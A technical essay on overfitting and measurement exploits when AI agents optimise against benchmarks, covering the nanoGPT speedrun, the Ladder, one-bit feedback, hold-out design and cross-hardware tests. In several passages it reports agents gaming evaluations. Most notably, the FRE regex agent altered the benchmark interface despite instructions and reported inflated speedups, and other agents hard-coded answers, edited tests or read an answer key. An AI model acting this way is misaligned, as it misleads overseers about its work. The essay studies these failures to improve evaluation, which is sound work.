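Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes an experiment whose rules included re-measurement. The company ran 153 agents, based on 18 models, on the nanoGPT speedrun, which involves training a small language model to a validation loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. The baseline needed 3,290 steps. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5, reduced this to 2,726 after 811 experiments in 8.7 days, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

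Agents could try out ideas with single runs, but because the loss varies with the random seed, they had to train the same recipe eight times to claim a record, using seeds they could not change. A script they could not edit accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859. A recipe with a true average loss of exactly 3.28 would pass about one time in a thousand.

This margin implies that a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.0013, so the best of 800 single runs of a recipe that barely missed the target would score about 3.276, which looks like a clear success. Fixing the number of runs at eight also mattered, because agents in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

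Prime Intellect also applied the eight-run test to the baseline. The public leaderboard had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 to pass. Comparing the agents' records with the older figure would have understated their progress by 40 steps.

However, the one-in-a-thousand risk applies to each claim, so an agent that submitted 100 recipes just short of the target would have almost a 10% chance of getting one accepted. An agent that made many claims could also gradually fit its recipe to the eight seeds, because they never change. A final test on eight new seeds would deal with both problems.

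The ranking of the models also has some selection bias. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one after about a day. Two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart at that point. If that is the average difference between runs, the best of three would be about 40 steps ahead of a typical run. The selection doesn't affect how good the winning recipe is, but a single new run of the same model would probably do worse than the selected one.

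The strongest agents managed noise by repeating borderline results on three seeds, and used eight only when a record seemed likely. After adding a component, they removed the others one at a time to see which still helped. They also kept track of gains too small to pass alone, which sometimes worked in combination. In 42 runs, the agent found that repeating a recipe on the same seed changes the loss only slightly, so comparing two recipes on a shared seed revealed smaller differences without extra compute.

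### When each score shapes the next attempt

The calculations so far assume that the agent's ideas don't depend on earlier scores. In a real run they do, and this adaptive reuse of the search set can create much more bias than picking the best of many attempts.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on a competition leaderboard. Suppose the leaderboard scores yes-or-no answers to 4,000 questions, and the correct answers are random, so nobody can predict them. A participant submits 500 sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and then takes the majority vote of the remaining sets on each question.

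Those sets are right about 50.6% of the time on average. By a simple calculation, the majority vote of 250 such sets gets about 58% of the leaderboard's questions right, but only 50% of any others. Picking the best of the 500 sets would give about 52.4%. After $k$ submissions scored on $n$ examples, the bias from the majority vote grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, while the bias from picking the best grows like $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$.

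Few agents would do this on purpose, but an agent does something similar when it combines dozens of small changes, each kept because it scored slightly better on the same examples.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives participants a new score only after they clearly reduce their error.

1. The organizer chooses a step size $\eta$, such as one percentage point, and sets the best error to infinity.
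2. The participant submits a model, and the organizer calculates its error on the hidden examples.
3. If this error is below the best error by more than $\eta$, the organizer rounds it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, stores it as the new best error and returns it.
4. Otherwise, the organizer returns the old best error.

Suppose the best error so far is 20% and the step is one percentage point. Models with errors of 19.4% and 35% both get the answer 20%, while a model with an error of 18.7% gets 19%. The participant can't tell which of the failed models came close, so the attack loses most of its information.

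The Ladder limits overfitting by limiting the number of possible histories. With a one-point step, the best score can improve only about 100 times, however many models the participant submits. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error is then at most of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which hardly grows with the number of submissions.

A fixed step size is hard to choose in advance, so the Ladder also has a version that sets its own. It requires an improvement of at least $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two models' errors on individual examples and $n$ is the number of examples. For two similarly accurate models that disagree on 10% of 5,000 examples, this is about 0.45 percentage points. Using this version on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition hardly changed the rankings. That competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the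 result shows only that the Ladder did no harm there.

According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data required for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Ten parallel agents that pool what they learn from ten separate Ladders would therefore need about ten times as much data. Connecting them all to one Ladder, with one shared best score, avoids the increase.

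### One bit per attempt

AIRA2's hidden evaluation kept the labels from the agent but returned a full score each time. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu reduce the feedback to a single bit:

1. Before the run, the team fixes a maximum number of submissions, $T$, and a maximum number of improvements.
2. The agent trains a model and submits it.
3. The harness compares its error on the hidden search set with the lowest error so far.
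4. If the new error is lower, the harness stores the model and returns "improved". Otherwise it returns "not improved".
5. The run ends when it reaches either maximum.

There is no minimum step, so even a tiny improvement counts. The protection comes from the small number of possible histories. The first model always counts as an improvement. By the $j$-th improvement, the agent has learned only which $j-1$ of the other $T-1$ submissions improved, so the number of possible histories is at most

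$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}.$$

Now suppose the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed. Each history then leads to exactly one model, and in principle one could list all $N_j$ models before looking at the search set. For any single model on that list, Hoeffding's inequality says that its score on $n$ independent examples differs from its true score by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that this happens to any model on the list is at most $N_j$ times as large. Setting that equal to an acceptable risk $\delta_j$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

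$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}.$$

For a search set of 5,000 examples, 50 submissions, and a total risk of 5% divided equally among seven improvements, the bound is:

| Improvement | Possible histories | Largest error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

If the agent saw exact accuracies instead, each score could take 5,001 values, and the same counting argument would allow an error of about 20 points after 50 submissions. With one-bit feedback, raising the limit from 50 submissions to 1,000 increases the last bound only from 4.7 to 6.4 points. Keeping the limit at 50 but using 50,000 examples instead of 5,000 reduces the bound from 4.7 to 1.5 points. A team that can get more data therefore has little reason to limit attempts.

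A bound of 4.7 points is too wide to confirm a one-point gain, though. A sharper inequality gives a tighter bound for classifiers that are right most of the time. On one image task with 94% accuracy, it narrowed the range to 2.5 points below the score and 2.0 above. A separate hold-out set used only once would still give a more precise estimate.

### What agents lose with one-bit feedback

Bertran, Roth and Wu tested agents based on Claude Opus on eight data sets. The tasks were to predict income from census records, classify synthetic gene data, judge the sentiment of sentences, classify images from two collections, and train a language model, an image generator and a reward model (which scores chatbot answers). They ran each task three times with full scores and three times with one-bit feedback, and checked the results on held-out data.

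On all eight data sets, the agents given one-bit feedback did as well on the hold-out as those given full scores, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, the one-bit agents' search-set and held-out accuracies differed by at most 1.9 points, well within the bounds. The researchers suggest that one bit is enough because agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large.

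The agents with full scores did not overfit noticeably either. So the benefit of one-bit feedback in these experiments was the guarantee, and providing it did not reduce performance. One-bit feedback might reduce performance in a search like the nanoGPT speedrun, where much of the progress came from small gains. An agent with one-bit feedback can't tell whether an attempt fell just short or failed badly, and would probably abandon some ideas that only needed another adjustment.

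Agents also need to know why a model fails, but they should learn this from questions outside the search set. *The Winner's Curse* took its examples of failures from a separate pool of 256 questions, so the agent could study the model's mistakes without learning about individual search questions.

### Short descriptions as a test for overfitting

Bertran, Roth and Wu also looked for overfitting in runs that had used full scores. They reasoned that a good strategy should fit into a very short description, but the peculiarities of thousands of search examples should not.

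Whenever an agent reached a new best score, a second agent read the record of the run and summarized the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, enough for a type of model, a learning rate and a few other settings. A third agent then had to train a model from scratch using only this summary and the training data, without access to the original code or the search set.

At 38 of 41 such checkpoints, the new model matched, beat, or came within 5% of the original's score. The three failures were on the image classification tasks, where the summary had left out important details. Agents that received no summary did only about as well as the first model of the original run, so the summaries carried useful information.

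The 5% tolerance is generous enough that an overfitted gain of a few points could go unnoticed. If the original model has an accuracy of 94%, a reproduced model with 89.6% still counts as a match. The mathematical guarantee for short descriptions covers only the reproduced model, not the original.

The researchers then tried to cause overfitting to see whether the test could detect it. They let agents read the search examples and their labels, told them to maximize the score above all else, and made some of the search sets much smaller. This time they allowed summaries of up to 128 tokens. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the search score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. The reproduced models fell short of the original score at all 38 of these and at 6 of the other 64.

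This is a good result, but the overfitting was extreme, since most of it came from training directly on the search examples. The false alarms would also matter more where overfitting is rare. If 5 of 100 results were overfitted, a test with these error rates would flag all 5 and about 9 sound ones.

A team with a hold-out can measure the gap directly. The summary test is useful when all the labelled data has already been used for training and search. It would probably have caught the Codex programs that hard-coded up to 41 verse numbers, because that many numbers don't fit into 32 tokens.

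### Why reused benchmarks have held up

Human researchers have reused the same test sets for years, apparently with little harm. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two popular image collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

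Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on the new tests because the new images were slightly harder. The order of the models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. If researchers had overfit their models to the old test images, the later models' advantage should have shrunk on the new ones.

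Also in 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. Participants saw the public scores throughout, while the final scores came from separate examples. Even among the best submissions, any overfitting typically affected accuracy by less than one percentage point. The few exceptions included a competition with only 90 public test examples and another whose roughly 4,000 brain recordings came from just seven people.

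Differences in the size and noisiness of the search sets help reconcile these findings with the large losses in other studies. Most of the competitions had thousands of examples or more, and Bertran, Roth and Wu used at least 5,000 in their main experiments. In contrast, the loops in *The Winner's Curse* overstated their results most with a search set of 16, and the agent in *cua-speedrun* had only six models to learn from. Zeng and colleagues' loops scored each version on a single noisy run per task. The history of ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that a team with a small or noisy search set will avoid such losses.

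### Data from the same source

The bounds for the Ladder and for one-bit feedback assume that the search examples are independent draws from the same source as the data on which the model will be used. Let $\hat{R}$ be the error on the search set, $R$ the error on unlimited data from the same source, and $R'$ the error in actual use. Then

$$R' - \hat{R} = (R' - R) + (R - \hat{R}).$$

Limiting feedback controls only the last term. The first term depends on how the environment of use differs from the source of the search set, so limiting attempts or feedback doesn't affect it. For ImageNet, a careful attempt to collect the same kind of images again still lowered the best model's accuracy by about 11 points.

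One-bit feedback would also not expose the parser's built-in table of one customer's field names, or a speedup that depends on one server's cache. The summary test can miss this kind of overfitting too. In one of the autoresearch runs, the biggest gain came from halving the batch size. "Halve the batch size" fits easily into 32 tokens, and a fresh agent with the same GPU and time limit would reproduce the gain.

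## Testing coding agents on workloads they have not seen

Finding out whether a gain carries over requires running the agent's program on workloads from a different source. In August 2026, Dan Luu, the programmer who wrote *The benchmarkpocalypse*, described doing this with a program that an agent had worked on for a month.

### A regex engine that won its benchmark

The program, FRE, is a regex engine. It finds text that matches a pattern called a regular expression, or regex (`colou?r` matches both "color" and "colour"). Luu had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write FRE and speed it up in a loop, using rebar, a large public suite of regex benchmarks. Luu told the agent not to overfit, but deliberately provided almost no supervision.

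FRE took about two weeks to roughly match the speed of the standard regex library for Rust, which is among the fastest regex libraries. After another two weeks, the agent reported that FRE was 1.4 times as fast as the Rust library, based on the geometric mean of all the rebar benchmarks.

Luu chose the benchmarks of ripgrep, a tool that searches files for text, as a hold-out. FRE took 10 times as long as the Rust library on these benchmarks. That figure leaves out some searches where FRE's running time grew so fast that Luu didn't wait for them to finish.

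Luu then told the agent that its work would be judged on a hold-out. After the agent worked further, FRE was 2.4 times slower than the Rust library on the hold-out overall, and 4 times slower on the benchmarks that Luu thought mattered.

Shortly before publishing, Luu spent a minute or two checking how the agent had run rebar. Despite instructions to run the benchmarks as published, the agent had changed their interface in a way that let FRE use extra optimizations. After the fix, FRE's result on rebar went from 1.4 times as fast as the Rust library to 1.5 times slower.

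An agent then worked on FRE for a few more hours and reported that it was 1.28 times as fast as the Rust library. Luu looked for another minute, found several more faults, and had them fixed, which left FRE 1.4 times slower. After another night the agent reported that FRE was 1.5 times as fast, and Luu stopped there.

### Separating the overfitting from the exploits

The changed interface was a measurement exploit, because the runs no longer measured what rebar is supposed to measure. The poor results on ripgrep's benchmarks are at least partly overfitting. The published ratios allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed. After the warning, FRE appeared to do $1.4 \times 2.4 \approx 3.4$ times worse on the hold-out than on rebar, relative to the Rust library. This splits into

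$$\underbrace{(1.4 \times 1.5)}_{\text{changed interface}} \times \underbrace{(2.4 / 1.5)}_{\text{different workload}} = 2.1 \times 1.6.$$

So by then the exploit explained more of the difference than the workload did. If the exploit was the same size before the warning, when FRE was 10 times slower on the hold-out, the workload would have accounted for a factor of about 6.7. These factors are approximate because the agent kept changing FRE, and the measurements may come from different versions.

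Even the factor of 1.6 may not be entirely due to overfitting. ripgrep normally uses the Rust library, which may therefore be unusually well tuned for ripgrep's searches. Running a third engine on both suites would help settle this. If that engine also fell further behind the Rust library on ripgrep's benchmarks, the choice of benchmarks would explain part of the gap.

The faults Luu found later were also of different kinds. One benchmark requires an engine to search a text line by line, but FRE searched the whole text at once. This is a measurement exploit, since FRE was timed on an easier task. In another case, FRE counted the matches of `(?s)^(.*)$` without reading the text. That pattern matches the whole text, so for ordinary text the count is always one. The shortcut is correct and fast on any machine, but few people would ever need it. It resembles the "benchmark specials" that SPEC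 forbids.

These faults also inflated the apparent rate of progress. Going from 1.5 times slower to 1.28 times as fast would be a 1.9-fold improvement in a few hours. After the fixes, the improvement was only about 7%.

The ripgrep benchmarks revealed none of the exploits, which Luu found by looking at how the agent had run the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports a similar result for programming problems where agents could easily hard-code answers or edit the tests. A language model judge was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and held-out tests added little. A team therefore needs to inspect the agent's work as well as test it on new workloads.

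### What a single run can establish

The FRE run, though only one example, is enough to show that an agent can overfit to a large benchmark suite even when its instructions forbid overfitting. It is much weaker evidence that telling an agent about a hold-out makes its work generalize.

There was no control, and the agent received the warning and extra running time together, so it might have fixed some of the slow searches without the warning. According to Luu's follow-up essay, *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* (2026), the agent also learned that it was doing poorly on the hold-out. That feedback could have helped even if merely mentioning a hold-out would not have.

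Luu also says that the figures are rough. Luu aimed to write the first essay in about half an hour, and two quick checks each found a mistake, so there are probably more. As in an earlier project, Luu found that the warning to the agent worked better than just telling it to write general code, but Luu had not tried enough examples to know whether this is usually true.

Comparisons of agents based on only a few runs can be misleading. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), Luu tested "caveman mode", which makes a model write tersely to save money. On one optimization task, the average cost after two runs was $12.45 with caveman mode and $40.38 without it. After 50 runs, the averages were $17.97 and $24.21, a much smaller saving. The same model's speedups on this task had a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points between runs. FRE's improvement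 from 10 times slower to 2.4 times slower is far larger, but nobody knows how much results vary between month-long runs.

A proper test would start several copies of the agent from the same version of FRE and give them equal time. One group would get no message, a second would be told again not to overfit, and a third would be told that a hold-out exists. A fourth would be told about the hold-out and also that they were doing poorly on it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) uses this kind of design to study a written rule against shortcuts such as data leakage. It runs seven agents on machine-learning tasks with and without the rule, and repeats each condition ten times for every type of task and data-set size.

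The second study by Askarbekuly and colleagues, on recognizing Quran verses, doesn't isolate the effect of such a warning either, because it also removed the expected answers from the error reports.

### Optimizing for one person's searches

FRE can also compile a regex into machine code, which may take several seconds but can make a long search faster. In the follow-up essay, Luu had an agent add this to ripgrep. The search starts with ripgrep's normal engine while FRE compiles the pattern in the background, then switches to the compiled version.

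Luu tested on real searches that the coding agent Codex had run on Luu's laptop. A few very simple long searches became 2 to 4 times as fast. On held-out searches representative of those long enough to benefit, the speedup was about 7%. Most of Codex's patterns are complex, and for many complex patterns the Rust library uses a clever method while FRE's compiler falls back on a naive one. Testing only a few simple patterns would have greatly overstated the speedup.

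In a separate experiment, an agent tuned FRE's ordinary engine on one set of these searches, and Luu tested it on later ones. After one round, ripgrep with FRE was 2% faster than standard ripgrep, and the agent was still working. FRE was meant to specialize in searches from this laptop, so later searches from the same laptop were the right hold-out, and it didn't matter that FRE had done badly on ripgrep's general benchmarks.

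About 94% of the patterns in the search log appeared only once, so the agent could not have gained much by memorizing patterns. But Codex often searched the same files again, so the hold-out is probably a weaker test for new files. Many of the longest patterns were lists of function or test names, and one that Luu printed came from the work on FRE itself. The searches may change when Luu moves to a different project, and the 2% would then have to be measured again.

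### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), a larger and better-controlled study, tested whether models can improve the scaffolds they work in. It used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games with no instructions. A model sees a grid of colored squares and has to work out the goal and the controls by playing. Scores for each game range from 0 to 100 and are higher for completing more levels in fewer moves.

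Each model wrote its own scaffold, which then played five games. The model revised the scaffold twice, each time after receiving the scores, records of play and costs, and nobody chose between versions. Lehmann and Vahdati tested the original and both revisions on the same five games and on 20 held-out games. Nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three independent attempts each, produced 27 scaffolds, 81 versions and 2,025 game evaluations.

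| | First version | Change after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Five search games | 26.13 | +8.42 |
| Twenty held-out games | 24.54 | +2.80 |

The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average gain could be useful or zero. A study of this size would usually miss an average gain much smaller than 6.5 points. The evidence that the two gains differ is stronger. The gap between them is 5.62 points, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77.

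This gap probably arose because the models fixed problems in the five games they saw, and some of these fixes did nothing for other games or made them worse. Selection bias can't explain the gap, because every model's final version counted, whatever its score. A difference in difficulty is also unlikely to explain it, because the two groups of games started with similar scores. The size of the gap depends somewhat on the choice of games, since leaving out one search game at a time changed it to between 3.02 and 7.84 points.

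Fifteen scaffolds ended with a higher held-out score than they started with, and 12 with a lower one. Many of these changes could be noise. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged scaffold ten times, its scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. If that is typical, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. But repeated tests confirmed the direction of two of the larger changes, a gain of about 31 points and a loss of about 17.

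The models could have kept an old version, but each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati then tried using whichever of the three versions had scored highest on the five search games. This rule kept the original in nine of the 27 cases, cut the number of scaffolds that got worse from 12 to 5, and raised the average held-out gain to 4.53 points. A search score can overstate the gain and still be useful for deciding which version to keep. However, they chose the rule after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new runs.

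The average also combines very different models. Some could hardly play, while GPT-6 Astra's scaffolds scored above 90. Without the three weakest combinations, the held-out gain was 4.82 points and the gap was 8.52. The study covers only two revisions, whereas a long run makes hundreds of attempts, so it can't show whether the gap would keep growing.

### Better scaffolds or just more attempts

Extra running time complicates the FRE result and can also make a scaffold look better than it is. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared having an agent revise a scaffold over five rounds with spending an equal budget on the original scaffold. The comparison used the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the agent could see each task's test results.

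With one attempt per task, the revised scaffolds solved 69.7% of tasks on average, and the original solved 67.6%. With five attempts per task, the revised scaffolds solved 79.0%, but the original solved 82.0%. Most of the apparent benefit of revising therefore came from trying each task several times. The revised scaffolds generalized poorly to tasks that had not guided the revisions.

Wang and colleagues, however, found that letting the agent adapt the scaffold to each ARC-AGI-3 game separately beat repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold by 80%. This specialization is intended, and it works when each game provides enough feedback to learn from.

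### EnvOpt's helpful and harmful changes

Some agents' improvements do carry over well to new workloads. In *ENVOPT*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) had one agent reorganize the files, databases and tools that a second agent uses, to make the second agent cheaper to run. For example, the first agent wrote short guides to frequently used commands and built an index of thousands of files.

Each step of the search used a new set of tasks, usually 20, without their answers. After each step, the researchers ran a validation set with answers, and stopped if the cost went up or the pass rate fell too far. On a third, unseen set of tasks, the cost fell by an average of 48% across five benchmarks, with similar or higher pass rates.

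Several changes were harmful. For example, in the Bleve code library, the agent added a check that rejected any bug fix containing a particular piece of code. This saved time on the tasks in step 2, but in step 3 the check rejected some correct fixes, and the working agent spent much longer getting around it. Step 3 used new tasks, so it acted as a small hold-out for step 2.

Hiding the answers stopped the optimizing agent from copying them, but it also meant the agent had to find its own way to tell whether quality had dropped. On a benchmark of office tasks, it sometimes judged quality by answer length or keywords, which often hurt performance on held-out tasks. The researchers noticed the problem on the validation set and changed the agent's instructions. This was a sensible use of the validation set, but afterward only the final test set could give an independent result.

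Another flaw went unnoticed through several rounds of new tasks. On a data-engineering benchmark, the agent wrote a tool in step 1 that split database commands at every semicolon, even inside quoted text. Until this was discovered in step 5, the working agent assumed its own commands were wrong and spent money rewriting them. The other changes saved so much that the total cost still fell by about half, which probably made the flaw easier to miss. The average result on a hold-out can be good even when some of the changes behind it are not.

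### Who should write the hold-out

The best source of test workloads is usually real work, such as a log of searches or files from customers. If there isn't enough of it, the workloads should be written by someone who knows how people use the program, not by the optimizing agent, which may leave out the same cases it neglected in the program.

Luu considered asking a model to write regex benchmarks for FRE, but didn't know enough about regexes to check the result and so didn't trust it. In the notes on agentic coding, Luu reports that benchmarks written by unsupervised agents were worthless, but that a little human direction made them usable. Models may get better at this, and they can already help produce many variations of a human's examples.

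A public suite is convenient, but it may overlap with the search set. The first few regex suites Luu looked at were already part of rebar. The suite may also be in the model's training data, and an agent with internet access can look it up.

Whoever writes the suite should also fix the weight of each workload before seeing any results. FRE was either 2.4 or 4 times slower than the Rust library, depending on which benchmarks counted. Luu had good reasons for preferring some of them, but a team that hopes for a particular result can also find good reasons to prefer the benchmarks that produce it.

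### How different and how large it should be

The inventory of the test environment shows which properties to vary. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark of 102 cases from open-source projects, varies the input size, the properties of the data and the program's runtime options. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) splits its data at random, by domain, by the source of the failure or by date, to test whether an improvement depends on the data behind it.

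Another useful test combines features that the search set tests separately. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents visible tests for individual features, then ran hidden tests that used several features together. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the drop was larger for smaller models.

The held-out workloads should still resemble the intended use. If the parser described earlier will only read log files, its speed on novels doesn't matter. Reporting results for familiar and unfamiliar workloads separately also helps, because an average of the two wouldn't show performance on either.

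How many workloads a team needs depends on how much the speedup varies between them. Suppose the natural logarithm of the speedup has a standard deviation $s$ across workloads. The standard error of its mean over $n$ independent workloads is then $s/\sqrt{n}$. If speedups typically differ from their average by a factor of two, $s$ is about 0.69, and with 25 workloads the average speedup is uncertain by about 15%. For a 7% gain to be twice its standard error, the team would need

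$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.69}{\ln 1.07}\right)^2 \approx 420$$

workloads. If they all came from two or three customers, even 420 would say little about the others.

A small suite is especially risky when the agent or the team tunes something on it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a prompt for a model that judges code. After tuning on 15 directories, the model agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but on the full suite of 54 repositories it agreed only 51.9% of the time. Hold-out sets can be much larger than search sets because they are run rarely. *HarnessCompass* (2026) uses 50 tasks for the search and 450 for the final test.

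### Whether to tell the agent

The team can reasonably tell the agent from the start that a hold-out exists. This takes no extra work, and the FRE run suggests that it might help. The instructions should also describe the intended use. An agent that has seen only files of 1 to 3 MB can't infer that the parser must handle 2 GB, and discovering this after a month would waste time. But the team should not list every difference between the hold-out and the search set, because the agent might then prepare only for those.

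The agent should not be able to reach the held-out tasks. An agent in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* read the answer key, and the researchers noticed only because it passed a test that was accidentally impossible to pass without the key. A team could include such a test on purpose to detect this kind of cheating. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) keeps the final tasks out of the agent's workspace, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

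Telling the agent its hold-out score, or even just that it is still doing poorly, lets the hold-out guide the search. A team that wants to give the agent feedback on new workloads should use a set separate from the hold-out and limit what the agent learns, for example with the Ladder.

### When to open it and when to replace it

Using a hold-out only at the end gives the most trustworthy result, but the team may find out very late that the run has failed. If Luu had tried ripgrep's benchmarks after two weeks, when FRE first matched the Rust library on rebar, Luu might have found the problem two weeks earlier. A long run therefore needs an interim hold-out as well as a final one. Ursekar and colleagues use a similar arrangement. Their agents see full details of the development tasks, only an average score on the validation tasks, and nothing from the test tasks until they submit a final version.

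For the parser, the plan might be:

| Suite | Contents | What the agent sees | When the team opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search set | 200 files from customer A, from March | Files, times and errors | At every attempt |
| Interim hold-out | 300 files from 15 other customers, from March | Nothing | Once a week, to decide whether to continue |
| Final hold-out | 420 files from 20 more customers, from April, including damaged and very large ones | Nothing | Once, after choosing the final version |

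If the interim result is bad, the team can stop the run or change the instructions. Each such decision fits the run a little more closely to the interim hold-out, so the last score on that hold-out can't serve as the final result.

The same applies if the final hold-out reveals a problem and the team sends the agent back to fix it. The hold-out files can then join the search set, and the next version needs new ones. This happened to ripgrep's benchmarks in the FRE run. The first result, 10 times slower, came from a true hold-out. The later figure of 2.4 came after that result had shaped the agent's instructions, so a fair test of the improved FRE would need a third set of searches.

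A team should also replace a hold-out if the agent has gained access to it, if it has become public, or if it no longer resembles actual use. The easiest replacement is a new batch of real work, such as next month's log files. If there is no new data, someone has to write workloads that match the old ones, which is difficult. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner et al., 2024) describes a method for writing matching hold-outs for public benchmarks that never had a private one. A simple first check that the new set matches the old is to run the original program on both. The results should be similar, because nobody has optimized that program for either set.

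## Running the result in other environments and tracing what it depends on

Testing on held-out files or searches can't show whether a gain depends on the server, the compiler or the time limit, because those stay the same. Checking this requires running the finished program in a different environment and, if the gain shrinks, finding out why.

### The crossover test

Running the program on a second machine shows how fast it is there, but not how fast a program tuned for that machine would have been. A crossover test shows both. The team runs the agent separately on machines A and B, then times both winning programs on both machines. Let $a$ and $b$ be the programs tuned on A and B, and let $T_A(b)$ be the time that $b$ takes on machine A. Each program's home advantage is then

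$$h_A = \frac{T_A(b)}{T_A(a)}, \qquad h_B = \frac{T_B(a)}{T_B(b)}.$$

If both are above 1, each program is faster on its own machine. If one is below 1 and the other above, the same program is faster on both machines, and the other search found a worse program.

Multiplying the two cancels out any difference in general quality. If $a$ is 1.2 times as fast as $b$ everywhere, $h_A$ rises by a factor of 1.2 and $h_B$ falls by the same factor. The geometric mean $\sqrt{h_A h_B}$ therefore measures only how much better each program fits its own machine.

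*KernelFoundry* includes a test of this kind on two Intel GPUs: the Arc B580, a separate graphics card, and the Arc 140V, which is part of a laptop processor. An evolutionary search wrote kernels for 20 KernelBench problems on each chip, using prompts that described the hardware. Three of the problems show how different the outcomes can be (times in milliseconds):

| Problem | On the 140V: tuned for 140V | On the 140V: tuned for B580 | On the B580: tuned for 140V | On the B580: tuned for B580 |
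|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, normalization, division | 0.269 | 0.401 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| Convolution, ReLU, added bias | 0.253 | 0.214 | 0.055 | 0.025 |
| Convolution, scaling, minimum | 0.088 | 0.454 | 0.041 | 0.040 |

On the first problem, each kernel is faster than the other on the chip it was optimized for. On the second, the kernel optimized for the B580 is faster on both chips. On the third, the two kernels are almost equally fast on the B580, but one is five times slower than the other on the 140V.

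On each chip, 70% of the kernels tuned for it beat their counterparts tuned for the other chip. The average speedup from using a chip's own kernels was 1.54× on the 140V and 1.11× on the B580. Without three of the kernels, the 140V average would also be 1.11×. The geometric means, which extreme values affect less, were 1.30× and 1.04×. Combined, they give $\sqrt{1.30 \times 1.04} \approx 1.16$, so tuning a kernel for its chip made it about 16% faster on average.

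The 70% figure can also mislead. Each kernel won on its own chip in only 8 of the 20 problems. In the other 12, one kernel was faster on both chips, though sometimes by very little. The agent ran only one search per chip, so some of the difference between the kernels is luck. Running it twice on each chip would show how much two winners from the same chip differ.

Whether a home advantage counts as overfitting depends on where the kernels will run. *KernelFoundry* aims to produce kernels that suit particular hardware, so there the advantage is successful specialization. For a company that tuned its kernels on a B580 and shipped them to laptops with a 140V, the fivefold slowdown in the third row would be overfitting.

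A company that wants to ship one kernel for both chips can use the same measurements to pick the better compromise for each problem. On 18 of the 20 problems, its choice would be at most 8% slower on either chip than the faster of the two kernels on that chip. On the other two, it would be 14% and 27% slower on one chip. So for most of these problems, timing both candidates on both chips before choosing would have been enough.

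### The same kernels on six GPUs

A crossover test requires a separate search for each machine. Running finished kernels on many machines takes less work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with six Nvidia GPUs in *KernelBenchX*. Five methods based on language models wrote kernels in Triton, a GPU programming language, for 176 tasks. The researchers timed PyTorch again on each machine, so every speedup compares a kernel with PyTorch on the same GPU.

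For the median kernel, the speedup on its best GPU was 2.15 times the speedup on its worst, about the ratio between 1.5× and 0.7×. The largest ratio was 21.4. On an A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on an L20, so testing only on the A100 would have made most of the kernels seem worth using.

Timing noise could not easily produce such a spread. If each speedup had a random error of 5%, the highest of six would typically be about 1.13 times the lowest. But overfitting can't explain all of the spread. About half of the correct kernels came from methods that wrote each kernel in a single pass, without timing results to overfit to. The speedup also depends on PyTorch, which may have better-tuned kernels for some GPUs than for others. The 2.15 therefore roughly indicates how much speedups vary between GPUs even without a long search, and a long search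 on one GPU could increase the variation.

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also compared hardware, but it tested whether agents can work on different platforms. The agents wrote new kernels for 110 PyTorch operations from scratch on each platform. With the model GLM-5.0, AutoKernel, an agent specialized in writing kernels, solved 87% of the operations on Nvidia hardware and 25% on chips from Iluvatar CoreX. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved at least 83% on every platform, but used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens on the other platforms as on Nvidia. On one platform from an unnamed vendor, Claude Code's correct kernels averaged 0.18 times the speed of the existing ones, compared with 0.86 on Nvidia.

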